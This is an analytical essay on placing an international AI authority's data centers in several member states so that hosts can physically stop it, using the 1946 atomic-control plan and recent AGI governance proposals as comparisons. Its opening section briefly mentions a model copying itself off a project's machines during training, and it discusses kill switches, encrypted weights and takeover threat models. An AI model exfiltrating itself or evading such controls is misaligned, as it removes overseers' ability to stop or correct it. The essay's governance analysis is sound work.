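# Spreading an international AI authority's data centers across member states as a physical veto

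## What would it mean for a host state to hold a veto over an AI authority's computers?

An international AI authority would be a body that states create by treaty to own or control the most advanced AI systems and the computers they run on. No such authority exists. One idea for keeping such an authority in check is to spread its data centers across many member states. Each host state could then stop some part of the authority's work, whatever the authority's council had decided, by cutting the electricity to a data center on its soil or sending police into the building. A physical veto is this ability to stop the work by acting on buildings, power lines or machines.

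An AI authority of this kind would own its data centers, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities where others handle nuclear material. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a strong version, in which only the consortium may develop advanced AI and its members forbid everyone else to train models above a set size.

Governments are a long way from putting the most advanced AI systems in international hands. In July 2026, Accascina observed in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026) that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine an AI laboratory's work. That same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which aims to promote international cooperation and global governance (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing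 World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). In September, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). These initiatives all concern oversight of, or cooperation on, AI that others build.

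### Why members would want a brake of their own

One worry is losing control of the AI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which considered a project under the sole control of the US government, argued that losing control of AI systems more capable than people would be irreversible, which rules out learning by trial and error. Harm could also come before any release, for instance if a model copied itself off the project's machines during training. The paper therefore recommended emergency pauses that either the technical staff or the leadership could trigger. But a government that has come to distrust both groups gains little from pauses that are internal to the project.

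The rest of the worry is about whoever directs the AI. The research organisation Forethought uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI rapidly led to systems far beyond human ability, the first project to get there could become a de facto world government unless others checked it quickly. The project might raise an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or keep anyone else from building a rival system. Forethought calls these examples speculative and says the outcome depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is, but that the evidence does not rule out the bad case.

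If several governments share control, the others can oppose one that turns authoritarian. But Forethought notes that outsiders would find a consortium harder to restrain than a single country, because it would have more military and economic power, could contain the whole semiconductor supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. An international authority would therefore probably face weaker external checks and depend more on its own members to restrain it.

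Member states might not get a second chance to design an AI authority. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time, with no competing states and with AI to help entrench it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shares the fear of permanent authoritarian lock-in, and argues more drastically that states should prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until the governance structures for it exist. If states do let an authority go ahead, a treaty clause allowing members to halt it works only if the authority complies. A physical veto is meant to work even if it doesn't.

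### What there is to stop

Compute is the usual word for AI chips and the data centers that house them. Hausenloy and colleagues chose it as the point of control because chips are physical objects that regulators can find and count, and because every AI system needs them, whatever its algorithms or data. They conceded that better algorithms may let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. That would also weaken a physical veto, because a host state's leverage over the authority depends on how much the authority needs the machines in that country.

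A data center needs chips, electricity, cooling, network links, storage and staff. The chips sit in servers mounted in racks. The servers normally draw electricity from the public grid through a substation, with batteries and generators in reserve. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling has to run whenever the chips do. Network links inside the building let thousands of chips work on one problem, and fiber-optic cables connect the building to users and other sites. Storage holds the data and the models. Staff replace failed parts, guard the doors and keep the software running, although some may work from another country.

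Training produces a model by running through enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would require members to seek approval for any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At that speed, one chip would need more than 30,000 years to reach the threshold, and a hundred thousand chips would need nearly four months. Real training runs don't reach that speed, so they would take longer with the same number of chips.

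Inference means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. It takes far less hardware per copy than training. One server or a small group of servers can be enough for a large model, although an authority with many users would run many copies at once. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. The weights are a file, and even those of a very large model fit on a few ordinary storage drives.

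A hundred thousand chips cannot leave a country unnoticed, but a model's weights can be sent abroad over a cable, which limits what a host can achieve by shutting a site. If the site is training a model, the shutdown stops the run, at least until the authority resumes it elsewhere from a saved copy. If the site is one of several running a finished model, the shutdown stops only the copies running there.

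### A vote, a key and a building

Member states could refuse the authority something by voting against it, withholding a cryptographic key, or using their custody of a site, meaning physical possession of the building and the machines.

Voting has the longest record. Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the global communications satellite network from the 1960s, weighted its members' votes by their use of the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the numbers. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could not fall below 50.5% under the interim agreements, so nothing could pass against its will. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some European members also had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, however, the extra requirement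 dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them for good. Votes give members real power, but members can also renegotiate them, as Intelsat's did when new agreements capped the American share at 40% from 1973.

A vote can block a new decision more easily than it can halt work already in progress. In Forethought's 2026 proposal, which has nine founding members, major decisions such as deploying a model need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so four founders could refuse a deployment. The proposal's list of major decisions does not include stopping a training run already under way, so that would apparently need only a simple majority. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so if it wanted the run to continue, the other eight founders could not vote to stop it.

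A key works differently, because withholding it has an effect even if nobody at the authority respects the refusal. Suppose the authority encrypts its model weights, so the file is useless without the key, and no single state holds the whole key. Under threshold key control, *n* holders each have a share of a secret, and any *m* of them together can use it. This relies on secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979.

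Shamir's method is simple enough to do by hand. Let the secret be the number 7, and let any two of three states be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The first state receives the height of the line at x = 1, which is 10. The second receives 13 and the third 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points, follow it back to x = 0 and read off the 7. A state that knows only its own 10 has learned nothing, since a line through that point could start from any height. (Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes the last statement exactly true.)

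For nine states of which any six suffice, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret key, and each state receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal s, but five points are compatible with every possible value of s, so five states that pool their shares learn nothing about it. If four of the nine states refuse, the other five therefore cannot recover the key. The dealer knows the key at the outset, so the members need either a dealer who reliably destroys the original or a procedure that creates the shares without a dealer.

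In general, *m* states can use the secret and *n* − *m* + 1 can block it. These numbers add up to *n* + 1, which is ten in this example, so lowering the number of states needed to block use raises the number needed to allow it by the same amount. Setting *m* at nine would give every state a veto, but losing a single share would then lock everyone out permanently. If six states have already opened the weights and somebody has kept a readable copy, states can't block use of that copy by withholding their shares.

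A state with custody of the authority's computers can shut them down without allies. It can order its grid operator to disconnect the site, or it can send in soldiers, even if a treaty forbids both. But it can shut down only the machines on its own territory, and the authority may have others elsewhere.

### Stopping, taking and using

A host state's control over a data center can include three different abilities. The host may be able to stop the machines, seize them by keeping the site and shutting the authority's people out, or use them. The ability to stop a system is disabling power, and the ability to make it work for one's own purposes is operating power. Disabling power is usually much easier to get. Anyone who can open a circuit breaker can halt a server, but running the authority's model requires its weights in readable form, working chips, and people who know the system.

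Under Forethought's proposal, a host state could stop the computers on its soil without being able to run the authority's model. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The model's weights would be encrypted, if that proves technically feasible, and decrypting them would take six of the nine founders acting together. If the United States sent troops into every project data center on its soil, it would hold the buildings and chips and could stop half of the authority's compute. But it could not run the authority's model unless five other founders joined in or the troops found a readable copy on a running machine. It might still be able to run some other model on the chips, but the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches that could disable the data centers, possibly from abroad.

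Forethought included the kill switches and the encryption specifically to guard against the largest host taking the data centers for itself once they have produced AGI. Physical control that might let a state restrain a dangerous authority might therefore also let it rob the authority or threaten the other members. The authority could try to make any one host's refusal harmless by keeping spare capacity and copies of the weights in other countries. The question is whether hosting the computers gives a state a power to disable them that the authority cannot remove, and what risks come with that power.

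## How did the 1946 plan for atomic energy use the location of plants as a safeguard?

The closest precedent is an American plan of 1946 to put atomic plants under international ownership and spread them among nations. That January, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, headed the committee that prepared the American position. A board of five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the plan. The board's chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and power stations. The State Department released the plan in March as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946).

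### What the Authority would own

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would mine the world's uranium and thorium, own the refineries and stockpiles, and run every plant able to make the explosive material for bombs. Some of these plants would separate uranium-235, the rare form used in bombs, from ordinary uranium, and the others would be large reactors that turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. Nations could still run small research reactors and, in time, some power stations under licence. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which it had contaminated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

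Lilienthal's group doubted that inspection alone would work. Programs for electricity and bombs share many of the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge a government's motives. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. This reasoning depended on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's technical premise that nobody could make atomic explosives or power on a large scale without uranium.

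### Why the plants had to be spread out

An Authority that owned every plant would still have to build each one in some country, and that country would usually have an army that could seize it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed that the Authority's charter include a plan for locating its property "so that a strategic balance may be maintained among nations". This balance was meant to protect nations if the United Nations or the Authority collapsed, or if one nation suddenly seized the plants and stockpiles on its soil.

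The 1946 plan's consultants started from the fact that the reactors at Hanford, the separation plants at Oak Ridge and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos were all in their own country, the United States. Other countries could rely only on American good intentions or on secret programs of their own. The consultants thought a nation that feared the United States would feel safer only as the Authority set up similar plants inside that nation's borders.

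The 1946 plan spread plants among nations as a safeguard against seizure. If one nation seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, so the seizure need not put them at a disadvantage. The plan did not rely on the Authority to defend a plant, because a UN military guard, though perhaps desirable, could be "little more than a token" against the host country's forces.

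Suppose, for illustration, that the Authority had twelve equal plants, two in each of six countries. A government that seized the two on its territory would gain a sixth of the world's capacity. The other five governments could take over the remaining ten and outproduce it five to one. If ten of the plants were in one country, that country could seize them and have the five-to-one advantage itself, and the others could do little about it in time.

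So the deterrent to seizing a plant was that other hosts could seize theirs. The consultants said openly, when discussing American security, that a seizure abroad would give the United States time to prepare for atomic war if it took over the plants on its own soil.

A seizure would also be a clear alarm. The consultants put great weight on simple, vivid signals because they had public opinion in mind as well as governments. They estimated that "a year or more" would pass after a seizure before the plants yielded enough weapons to have an important influence on the outcome of a war. Other nations could use that time to take whatever defensive measures they chose. The estimate did not rule out a first bomb in less than a year.

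The estimate depended on the Authority designing its plants to pose as little danger as possible, keeping its stocks of bomb material small, and denaturing or diluting them where it could. A host that seized a large store of concentrated material would presumably need less time. It was doubtful that denaturing would work. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a history written for the US Congress, observed that nobody had demonstrated it in practice even 25 years later.

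### Would the hosts have had a veto?

The consultants spread the plants so that states could not profit by seizing them, not so that a host could stop the Authority. To restrain the Authority, they proposed that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They also wanted to keep it from becoming too powerful by giving it an international staff and leaving as much activity as possible in national hands.

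Strategic balance works only if the other hosts can run the plants they take over, while a physical veto requires only that hosts can disable the facilities they hold.

The same layout would still have given host countries a veto of sorts. Soldiers who could overwhelm a token guard could also have ordered a reactor shut down. Separation plants used a great deal of electricity, so a host might have been able to stop one without soldiers by cutting its power, unless the Authority supplied the plant from its own reactor.

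Each host's veto would have been small, though. In the twelve-plant example, a host that shut its two plants would leave the Authority with ten. An even spread limits both what a host gains by seizing its plants and what the Authority loses if the host stops them. The host would also have no control over the uranium and plutonium that the Authority had already made and stored in other countries.

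Mines were an exception, because the Authority could choose where to build a reactor but not where the ore was. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report noted that rich deposits occurred in relatively few places. A country with one of the main mines could have stopped plants in several other countries by withholding ore until their stocks ran out. A host's power to stop the Authority would have depended less on how many sites it had than on whether plants elsewhere could run without them.

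A host that stopped a reactor could also have lost part of its own power supply. The large reactors would give off a lot of heat, and the consultants hoped that later designs would turn it into electricity. The Authority could then hand the electricity to the host at the edge of the power station, and the host would decide how to distribute and use it. The host would also choose the plant's site within its borders to suit its own economy. A data center, by contrast, only consumes electricity, so a government that disconnects one has more for other users, though it might lose rent or access to the AI.

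### The years before the balance existed

The Authority would have needed years to build plants in other countries, and until then the existing plants would stay where they were. The consultants at first said little about this period, but Wu recounts that Acheson's committee made them add a discussion of it. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, whereas the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Giving up the American monopoly in one step would therefore make the Soviet Union militarily superior. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the plan to set out the stages as explicitly as possible, so that Americans could see what position they would be in if another country double-crossed them.

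The consultants thought it was bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan. They gave in and wrote the passage because somebody else would otherwise have written it.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report openly stated that such plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down. The United States would also keep people with practical experience of making bombs, which the consultants thought could be gained only by making them. The report left negotiators to set the timetable for handing over the plants. Acheson's covering letter added that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some later stage, but not when the Authority began work.

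The Authority's first task was to take control of raw materials everywhere, including in the Soviet Union, and only later would it build plants outside the United States. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would have given up control of its uranium while every large plant was still on American soil. The consultants had written that a country in that position had no security except American good intentions. They replied that the American monopoly would end anyway, probably within five to twenty years, and that international control would if anything end it sooner. But a government that doubted the later stages would ever come had little reason to agree to the first one.

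An AI authority that took over existing data centers would inherit their locations in the same way. A treaty could promise an even spread, but until the remaining data centers were built, only the countries with existing ones would have a physical veto over the authority.

### From the American plan to the UN debates

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a stricter version of the plan to the UN Commission on June 14, 1946. He told the delegates in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction. The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement, but Baruch added set penalties for violations and demanded that no country be able to use its veto to escape them. A majority would decide instead, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the making of the bomb.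 Baruch was more flexible than the consultants on raw materials. After mining executives objected to international ownership, he asked only that the Authority have "dominion" over uranium and thorium.

Strategic location remained part of the plan after these changes. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists the protection and strategic location of the Authority's property as one element of the American proposal.

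The Commission's first report to the Security Council, sent at the end of 1946, listed "the dangers of seizure" among the risks that controls must reduce, alongside secret production and the diversion of material. The members could not agree on how to treat governments that obstructed the controls. Mexico had proposed a clause denying every government the power to obstruct control or inspection "through the exercise of any right of veto or otherwise", according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946). A treaty can abolish a government's right to vote no, and the words "or otherwise" might also forbid it to lock a gate or cut a power line, but the government would still be physically able to do either.

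The second report, of September 1947, dealt with location in more detail. According to Wu's summary, it recommended that the treaty fix the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles, so that no place had enough to gain a military advantage. The international agency (the Commission's term for the Authority) could not set this policy itself, because the distribution affected the security of the whole world. The agency would agree on each plant's exact site with the host country, and would own the plants and materials only as a trustee for all the signatories.

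The members adopted these rules partly to keep the agency from abusing its power, but the rules would also have protected the hosts' leverage. If the agency could choose its sites freely, it could move work away from a troublesome host until that host had no work left to stop. A treaty requiring the agency to keep a certain share of its plants in each region would make this harder. A physical veto may therefore depend as much on who can change the locations as on where the sites are at the start.

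### What the Soviet Union objected to

The Soviet Union rejected international ownership itself, so the location of plants did little to win it over. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called such ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He expected it to lead to interference in states' internal affairs and to arbitrary decisions by the control body on domestic matters. He also insisted that states ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up a system of control, whereas the Americans wanted working safeguards first.

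Gromyko's fear of arbitrary decisions had some basis in the rules on location. The large reactors would produce electricity as well as plutonium, and the number a country could have would depend on strategic balance. A vast country with poor transport might want far more atomic power than an even distribution would allow. The Soviet Union could refuse to sign a treaty if it disliked the quotas. But once it had signed, a body in which it expected to be outvoted would apply the treaty's principles, and new discoveries could change which plants counted as dangerous. The Soviet Union could therefore see the location rules as a cap on its industry, even though they were meant to reassure it about American plants.

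The Spectator's review *Russia and the Bomb* (1948) described *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, a 1948 book by the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, as essentially a defence of the Russian attitude in the Commission. Blackett devoted the first third of the book to the military effect of atomic bombs. He argued that they were not an entirely different order of weapon from earlier ones, and so did not call for drastically new political treatment. If he was right, a state had less reason to let a majority of foreign governments decide where its power stations would go than if one bomber could decide a war.

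The Commission had still not settled the numbers in 1949. *Memorandum of Conversation*, written that year by the deputy American representative, Osborn, records that General McNaughton of Canada was anxious to discuss quotas, meaning each country's share. The British Foreign Office was thinking of dropping ownership by the international agency, hoping the Soviet Union would offer a concession in return. The Commission had already reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, two months after news of the first Soviet atomic explosion. No country ever hosted one of the Authority's plants, so nobody knows whether strategic balance would have deterred a seizure.

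### What carries over to AI chips

The 1946 plan relied on uranium being both indispensable and hard to find. The assumption that it was hard to find soon weakened, because prospectors found uranium in places where nobody had expected it. Compute is also indispensable, but factories can make more chips, so a distribution of data centers that was balanced when states signed the treaty could soon become unbalanced.

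Chips also have many uses. Under the consultants' plan, any uranium mine outside the Authority was a violation, whatever its purpose. A data center outside an AI authority might be used to forecast the weather, so inspectors would again have to judge what its owner intended. A ban on all large training runs outside the authority, such as the one Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, would help, but inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

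If a host country seized one of the authority's data centers, that would be about as clear a signal as seizing a reactor, because the authority's staff would be expelled and its connection to the machines cut. But a host might not need to seize anything if it could copy a model's weights. An audit can detect the theft of plutonium because the store holds less afterward, whereas copying weights leaves the original file unchanged.

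Copying also makes it harder to balance power by dividing the sites among countries. A country with a sixth of the plutonium plants can make a sixth of the plutonium, but a data center with a sixth of the chips may hold the whole model, since a site normally needs all the weights to run it. Encrypting the weights could serve the purpose that denaturing was supposed to serve for atomic fuel, but the scheme would then depend on the encryption holding up with soldiers in the building. Copying helps the other members as well, because they can still have the model at their own sites after one host takes a copy.

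The delay after a data center is seized could be much shorter than a year. A reactor has to irradiate uranium for some time before it yields plutonium, and somebody then has to extract the plutonium and build the bombs. Seized chips are already finished, so a host with a readable copy of the model might be using them very soon. In 1946 the other nations could have spent the year taking over their own plants and learning to make weapons. If the delay were only a few weeks, other states would need to be able to run the authority's AI on their own machines before any seizure. To restore the balance the consultants had in mind, the authority would therefore have to give many states that ability in advance, which a physical veto does not require, and each of them could misuse it.

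## Which AI proposals would spread data centers across countries, and why?

Several published plans specify where the computers for advanced AI should be located, but hardly any rely on the host state to shut them down. One plan gives that power to the leaders of all the founding countries, and another gives it to a neighboring rival power. Others would concentrate the chips in a few places so that inspectors could monitor them more easily.

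### Half in the United States, with switches elsewhere

Forethought calls its 2026 proposal "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation. It would put half of the compute in the United States, mainly to persuade the Americans to join. Electricity is also generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries, and the supply would be easier to expand. This location rule would not restrain the United States, so the kill switches and the encrypted weights would have to do so.

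The proposal doesn't specify whether any one of the nine founders' leaders could use the switches to shut everything down, or whether several would have to agree. If one leader was enough, New Zealand could stop a training run that the other eight governments wanted. If it took several, the switches would work more like the split key to the weights.

An appendix to the proposal gives a draft treaty in plain English, which mentions neither the kill switches nor the encryption. The draft puts half of the compute in the United States and the other half "on the territory of a Founding Member country or countries", so a single country, such as Canada, could host all of the second half. Seven of the nine founders would then have no data center to shut down. To give many members a physical veto, the treaty would need to set a minimum number of host countries or a maximum share for each.

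Some founding countries would have leverage even without hosting data centers. Forethought chose the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because chip production depends on them, and suggests that they could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines if the United States refused to share control. But an embargo would only restrict the project's supply of new chips, and wouldn't stop the chips already running.

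The note's author describes it as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and did not plan to continue this line of research. The aim was to give others a concrete plan to criticise, in case some event suddenly made governments willing to set up such a project. In a footnote, the author reports becoming more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it, partly because companies may have enough commercial reason to make their AI safe without it.

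### Letting each member destroy its own chips

The US government might not accept foreign leaders having a switch for data centers in Texas. Another footnote in the proposal acknowledges this and describes a milder variant, credited to Lukas Finnveden. Each founding member would own a set fraction of all the chips and could destroy its own chips at any time if it thought other countries were breaking the agreement.

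The United States would give up less under this arrangement because no other government could interfere with American chips. The other founders would also be less protected. A founder that suspected an American takeover could deny the United States only that founder's own share of the compute. If all eight other founders did this, the United States would have fewer chips to seize, but it would be the only member with any left.

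The footnote does not specify where each member's chips would be, though their location would greatly affect how much the owner needs a way to destroy them remotely. If they were in the owner's country, the variant would be close to a physical veto, and the owner would hardly need one because its own police could destroy the servers. If a Dutch share of the chips were in the United States, the Netherlands would need a remote mechanism much more, since American troops could otherwise seize the chips.

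Destroying chips is also cruder than switching them off, because it can't be reversed. A government that cuts the power for a week can restore it and resume negotiating. If it destroyed its chips, it would lose both its investment and its leverage, so it would probably hesitate longer and might act too late.

### Building within a rival's reach

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, describes how states might deter one another from dominating the world with AI, even without a treaty. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, if one state tried to dominate, its rivals would sabotage its AI project, perhaps by secretly degrading a training run and at the extreme by bombing data centers. Many American data centers are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, so a missile attack on them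 could easily start a world war.

*AI 2040: Plan A* would set up a similar arrangement by agreement, but with the data centers that could be attacked located abroad. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it as "a recommendation, not a prediction"; Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release on July 9. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), describes the plan's enforcement as a version of MAIM.

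Under Plan A, each government would go on regulating its own companies instead of handing that job to a single authority. The companies would have to publish their research, and each country could inspect the other's data centers. The location of the data centers would matter only if this agreement broke down. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

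The later a collapse came, the more dangerous it would be, because countries would have kept building data centers in the meantime. The fear is of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. More chips would make this faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), an essay by Tom Davidson, works out how much faster from the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so by 2033 the speed-up would be

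5 × 5 = 25

and by 2040, after four steps, it would be

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These figures assume that automated research can speed up in this way at all, which is disputed. Because of this risk, the plan would have the two powers destroy the compute built since the deal began if it collapsed, leaving them with roughly what they had before.

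Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, described two ways of doing this in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Engineers could design American chips to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips to need one from the United States. Or the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, Chinese troops could take the American sites and American troops could take the Chinese ones. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before the soldiers reached them, leaving neither side with the chips and without either having fired missiles at the other's home territory.

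He recommends using both methods, because people distrust them for different reasons. Someone might hack a chip that depends on a code, but soldiers at the gate are hard to fool. Some of the people he consulted, however, thought the United States would never agree to put its data centers in Mongolia.

### What the hosts could do under Plan A

Under the plan, the job of destroying the data centers falls to the rival, and the host is chosen largely because it is near the rival. Kokotajlo does not insist on a particular host, and would look for another if Canadians refused. He acknowledges that the host could also destroy the data centers, since they would be on its territory, and he calls this "a huge concession" to the host. A country like Mongolia, which he says has no AI industry, might also demand to see what the data centers were doing, or to own some of them.

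Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, presents hosting data centers as a reward in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Countries other than the United States and China would follow the rules as observers without a real vote. In return, they would get access to the AI, a share of the wealth and data centers on their territory. An observer that failed to influence a decision could still cut the power to a superpower's machines on its territory.

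A host might find it hard to use that power independently. Canada could shut down Chinese data centers, and China would be too far away to stop it easily. But the United States would care a lot whether those data centers kept running, and would put heavy pressure on Canada either way. A host picked because it is within a great power's reach would probably struggle to judge impartially between the great powers.

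Friedman objects that the plan treats the hosts as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors". He expects host governments, and others the plan needs, to bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to the technology. Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers, especially if the argument for it is that Canada is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't think this part of the plan would be especially hard if the economics work. He and Friedman could both be right, because a country might welcome the jobs but want terms that neither superpower had planned for.

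### Would anyone press the button?

Davidson mainly doubts that the rival would go through with the destruction. In a nuclear standoff, the threat of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, which preserves the peace. Under Plan A, the same restraint would let the other side get away with breaking the deal. If the United States began an intelligence explosion, China could destroy the American data centers and expect to lose its own in return, or it could keep its data centers and join the race.

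The losses would also be unequal. Each country would keep some chips in storage that the other could not reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. On Davidson's figures, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 percent, less than two to one. After both sides had destroyed what they could reach, the United States would have 80 percent of what remained and China 8 percent, or ten to one. So by punishing an American violation this way, China would lose most of what it had gained on the United States since the deal began.

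Being able to destroy data centers might not be enough, because by the 2030s of the scenario, factories and robots could quickly replace them. The plan therefore also puts chip factories and robots in zones that the rival can destroy. Carrying out the threat would then wreck most of both economies, so Davidson thinks a government would be unlikely to do it. He suggests that, as the stock of compute grows, governments could let very reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when the systems detect a violation.

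Kokotajlo answers that the cost should be high, because he doesn't want countries to destroy one another's chips over a tariff. A government that believed it was about to lose everything would still accept heavy economic damage to prevent it. He and Davidson disagree about how frightened governments would stay. Davidson points out that presidents change and public support for a slowdown may fade. Kokotajlo concedes that other countries might let the United States go ahead if they thought the result would probably be fine, but says this would still be safer than the present race.

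A host state would find it easier to shut down an international authority's site, because it would not necessarily be destroying anything of its own and could stop the machines without destroying them. But it would also be more tempted to use the veto in a dispute unrelated to AI, which Kokotajlo's proposal is meant to prevent by making the veto require a large sacrifice.

Plan A also offers little guidance on disputes that don't justify destruction. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works, which alarms American regulators. The US president calls Xi Jinping, the two threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Under the plan, countries would ban whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), objects that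 international agreements normally give states a procedure so that they don't have to settle everything by threats. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. An authority with a council and voting rules would have such a procedure, and its members would need a physical veto only if that procedure failed.

### More than two powers

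Building data centers next door to a rival works only if there is one rival. Davidson assumes that if Europe caught up with the United States and China, it would have to put some of its data centers within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could not then destroy all of Europe's compute by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China might side with Europe instead.

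An authority with nine members would have a worse version of this problem, because no data center can be close to all nine. Putting sites in different countries gives each host power over some of the machines. To give every member power over all of them, the authority would need a remote mechanism, such as a code or a switch. Forethought's proposal includes both switches and sites in different countries, but it spreads the sites for other reasons.

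Giving more governments a shutdown switch raises the risk that one of them will use it for the wrong reasons. Kokotajlo expects hard negotiations over who gets to destroy what, and says that North Korea probably shouldn't be able to destroy all the compute. Spreading data centers across countries limits the damage a reckless government can do, because it can shut down only the data centers it hosts, whereas a master switch would let it shut down all of them.

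### The case for keeping the chips together

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would put compute in a few remote sites and give its members collective off-switches. About 30 percent of the members could trigger a shutdown, though that figure is only illustrative, and in the extreme case members could resort to military strikes. At that threshold, any three countries in a body of ten could stop all the work, even if they hosted no chips. If each of the ten instead hosted a tenth of the machines and there were no off-switches, three countries could shut down only 30 percent of the machines.

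*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also proposes gathering chips together. Its draft treaty would move them into declared facilities that inspectors monitor. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence for now, so its treaty does not have to restrain an authority that is building it.

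Both plans favour concentration chiefly because it makes monitoring easier. At each site, inspectors have to count the chips, make sure that nobody removes any, and find out what the machines are doing. Adding sites takes more inspectors and equipment, and creates more chances to hide a forbidden training run. An authority would also have reason to limit the number of sites because a thief could steal the weights from any site that holds a copy.

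Plan A agrees about the monitoring, although it proposes building abroad. It estimates that the United States and China could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips through customer records and the power use of large data centers. The two countries would then move the chips to licensed sites that the other side could audit. 80,000 Hours reports that monitoring equipment might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. If that estimate is right, an authority could afford to monitor many sites. However, the equipment still needs development, and Friedman notes that work on important parts of it is behind schedule or has not begun.

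Chips can be gathered into a few large buildings and still be spread across many countries. Ten large data centers in ten countries would be easier to inspect than a thousand server rooms in one. Concentrating chips conflicts with a physical veto when it also reduces the number of host countries, because whoever governs the remaining territory then has custody of most of the machines. That government could stop nearly all the computing by cutting the power, or could send in troops and keep the site, while the other members would have no data center of their own to shut down.

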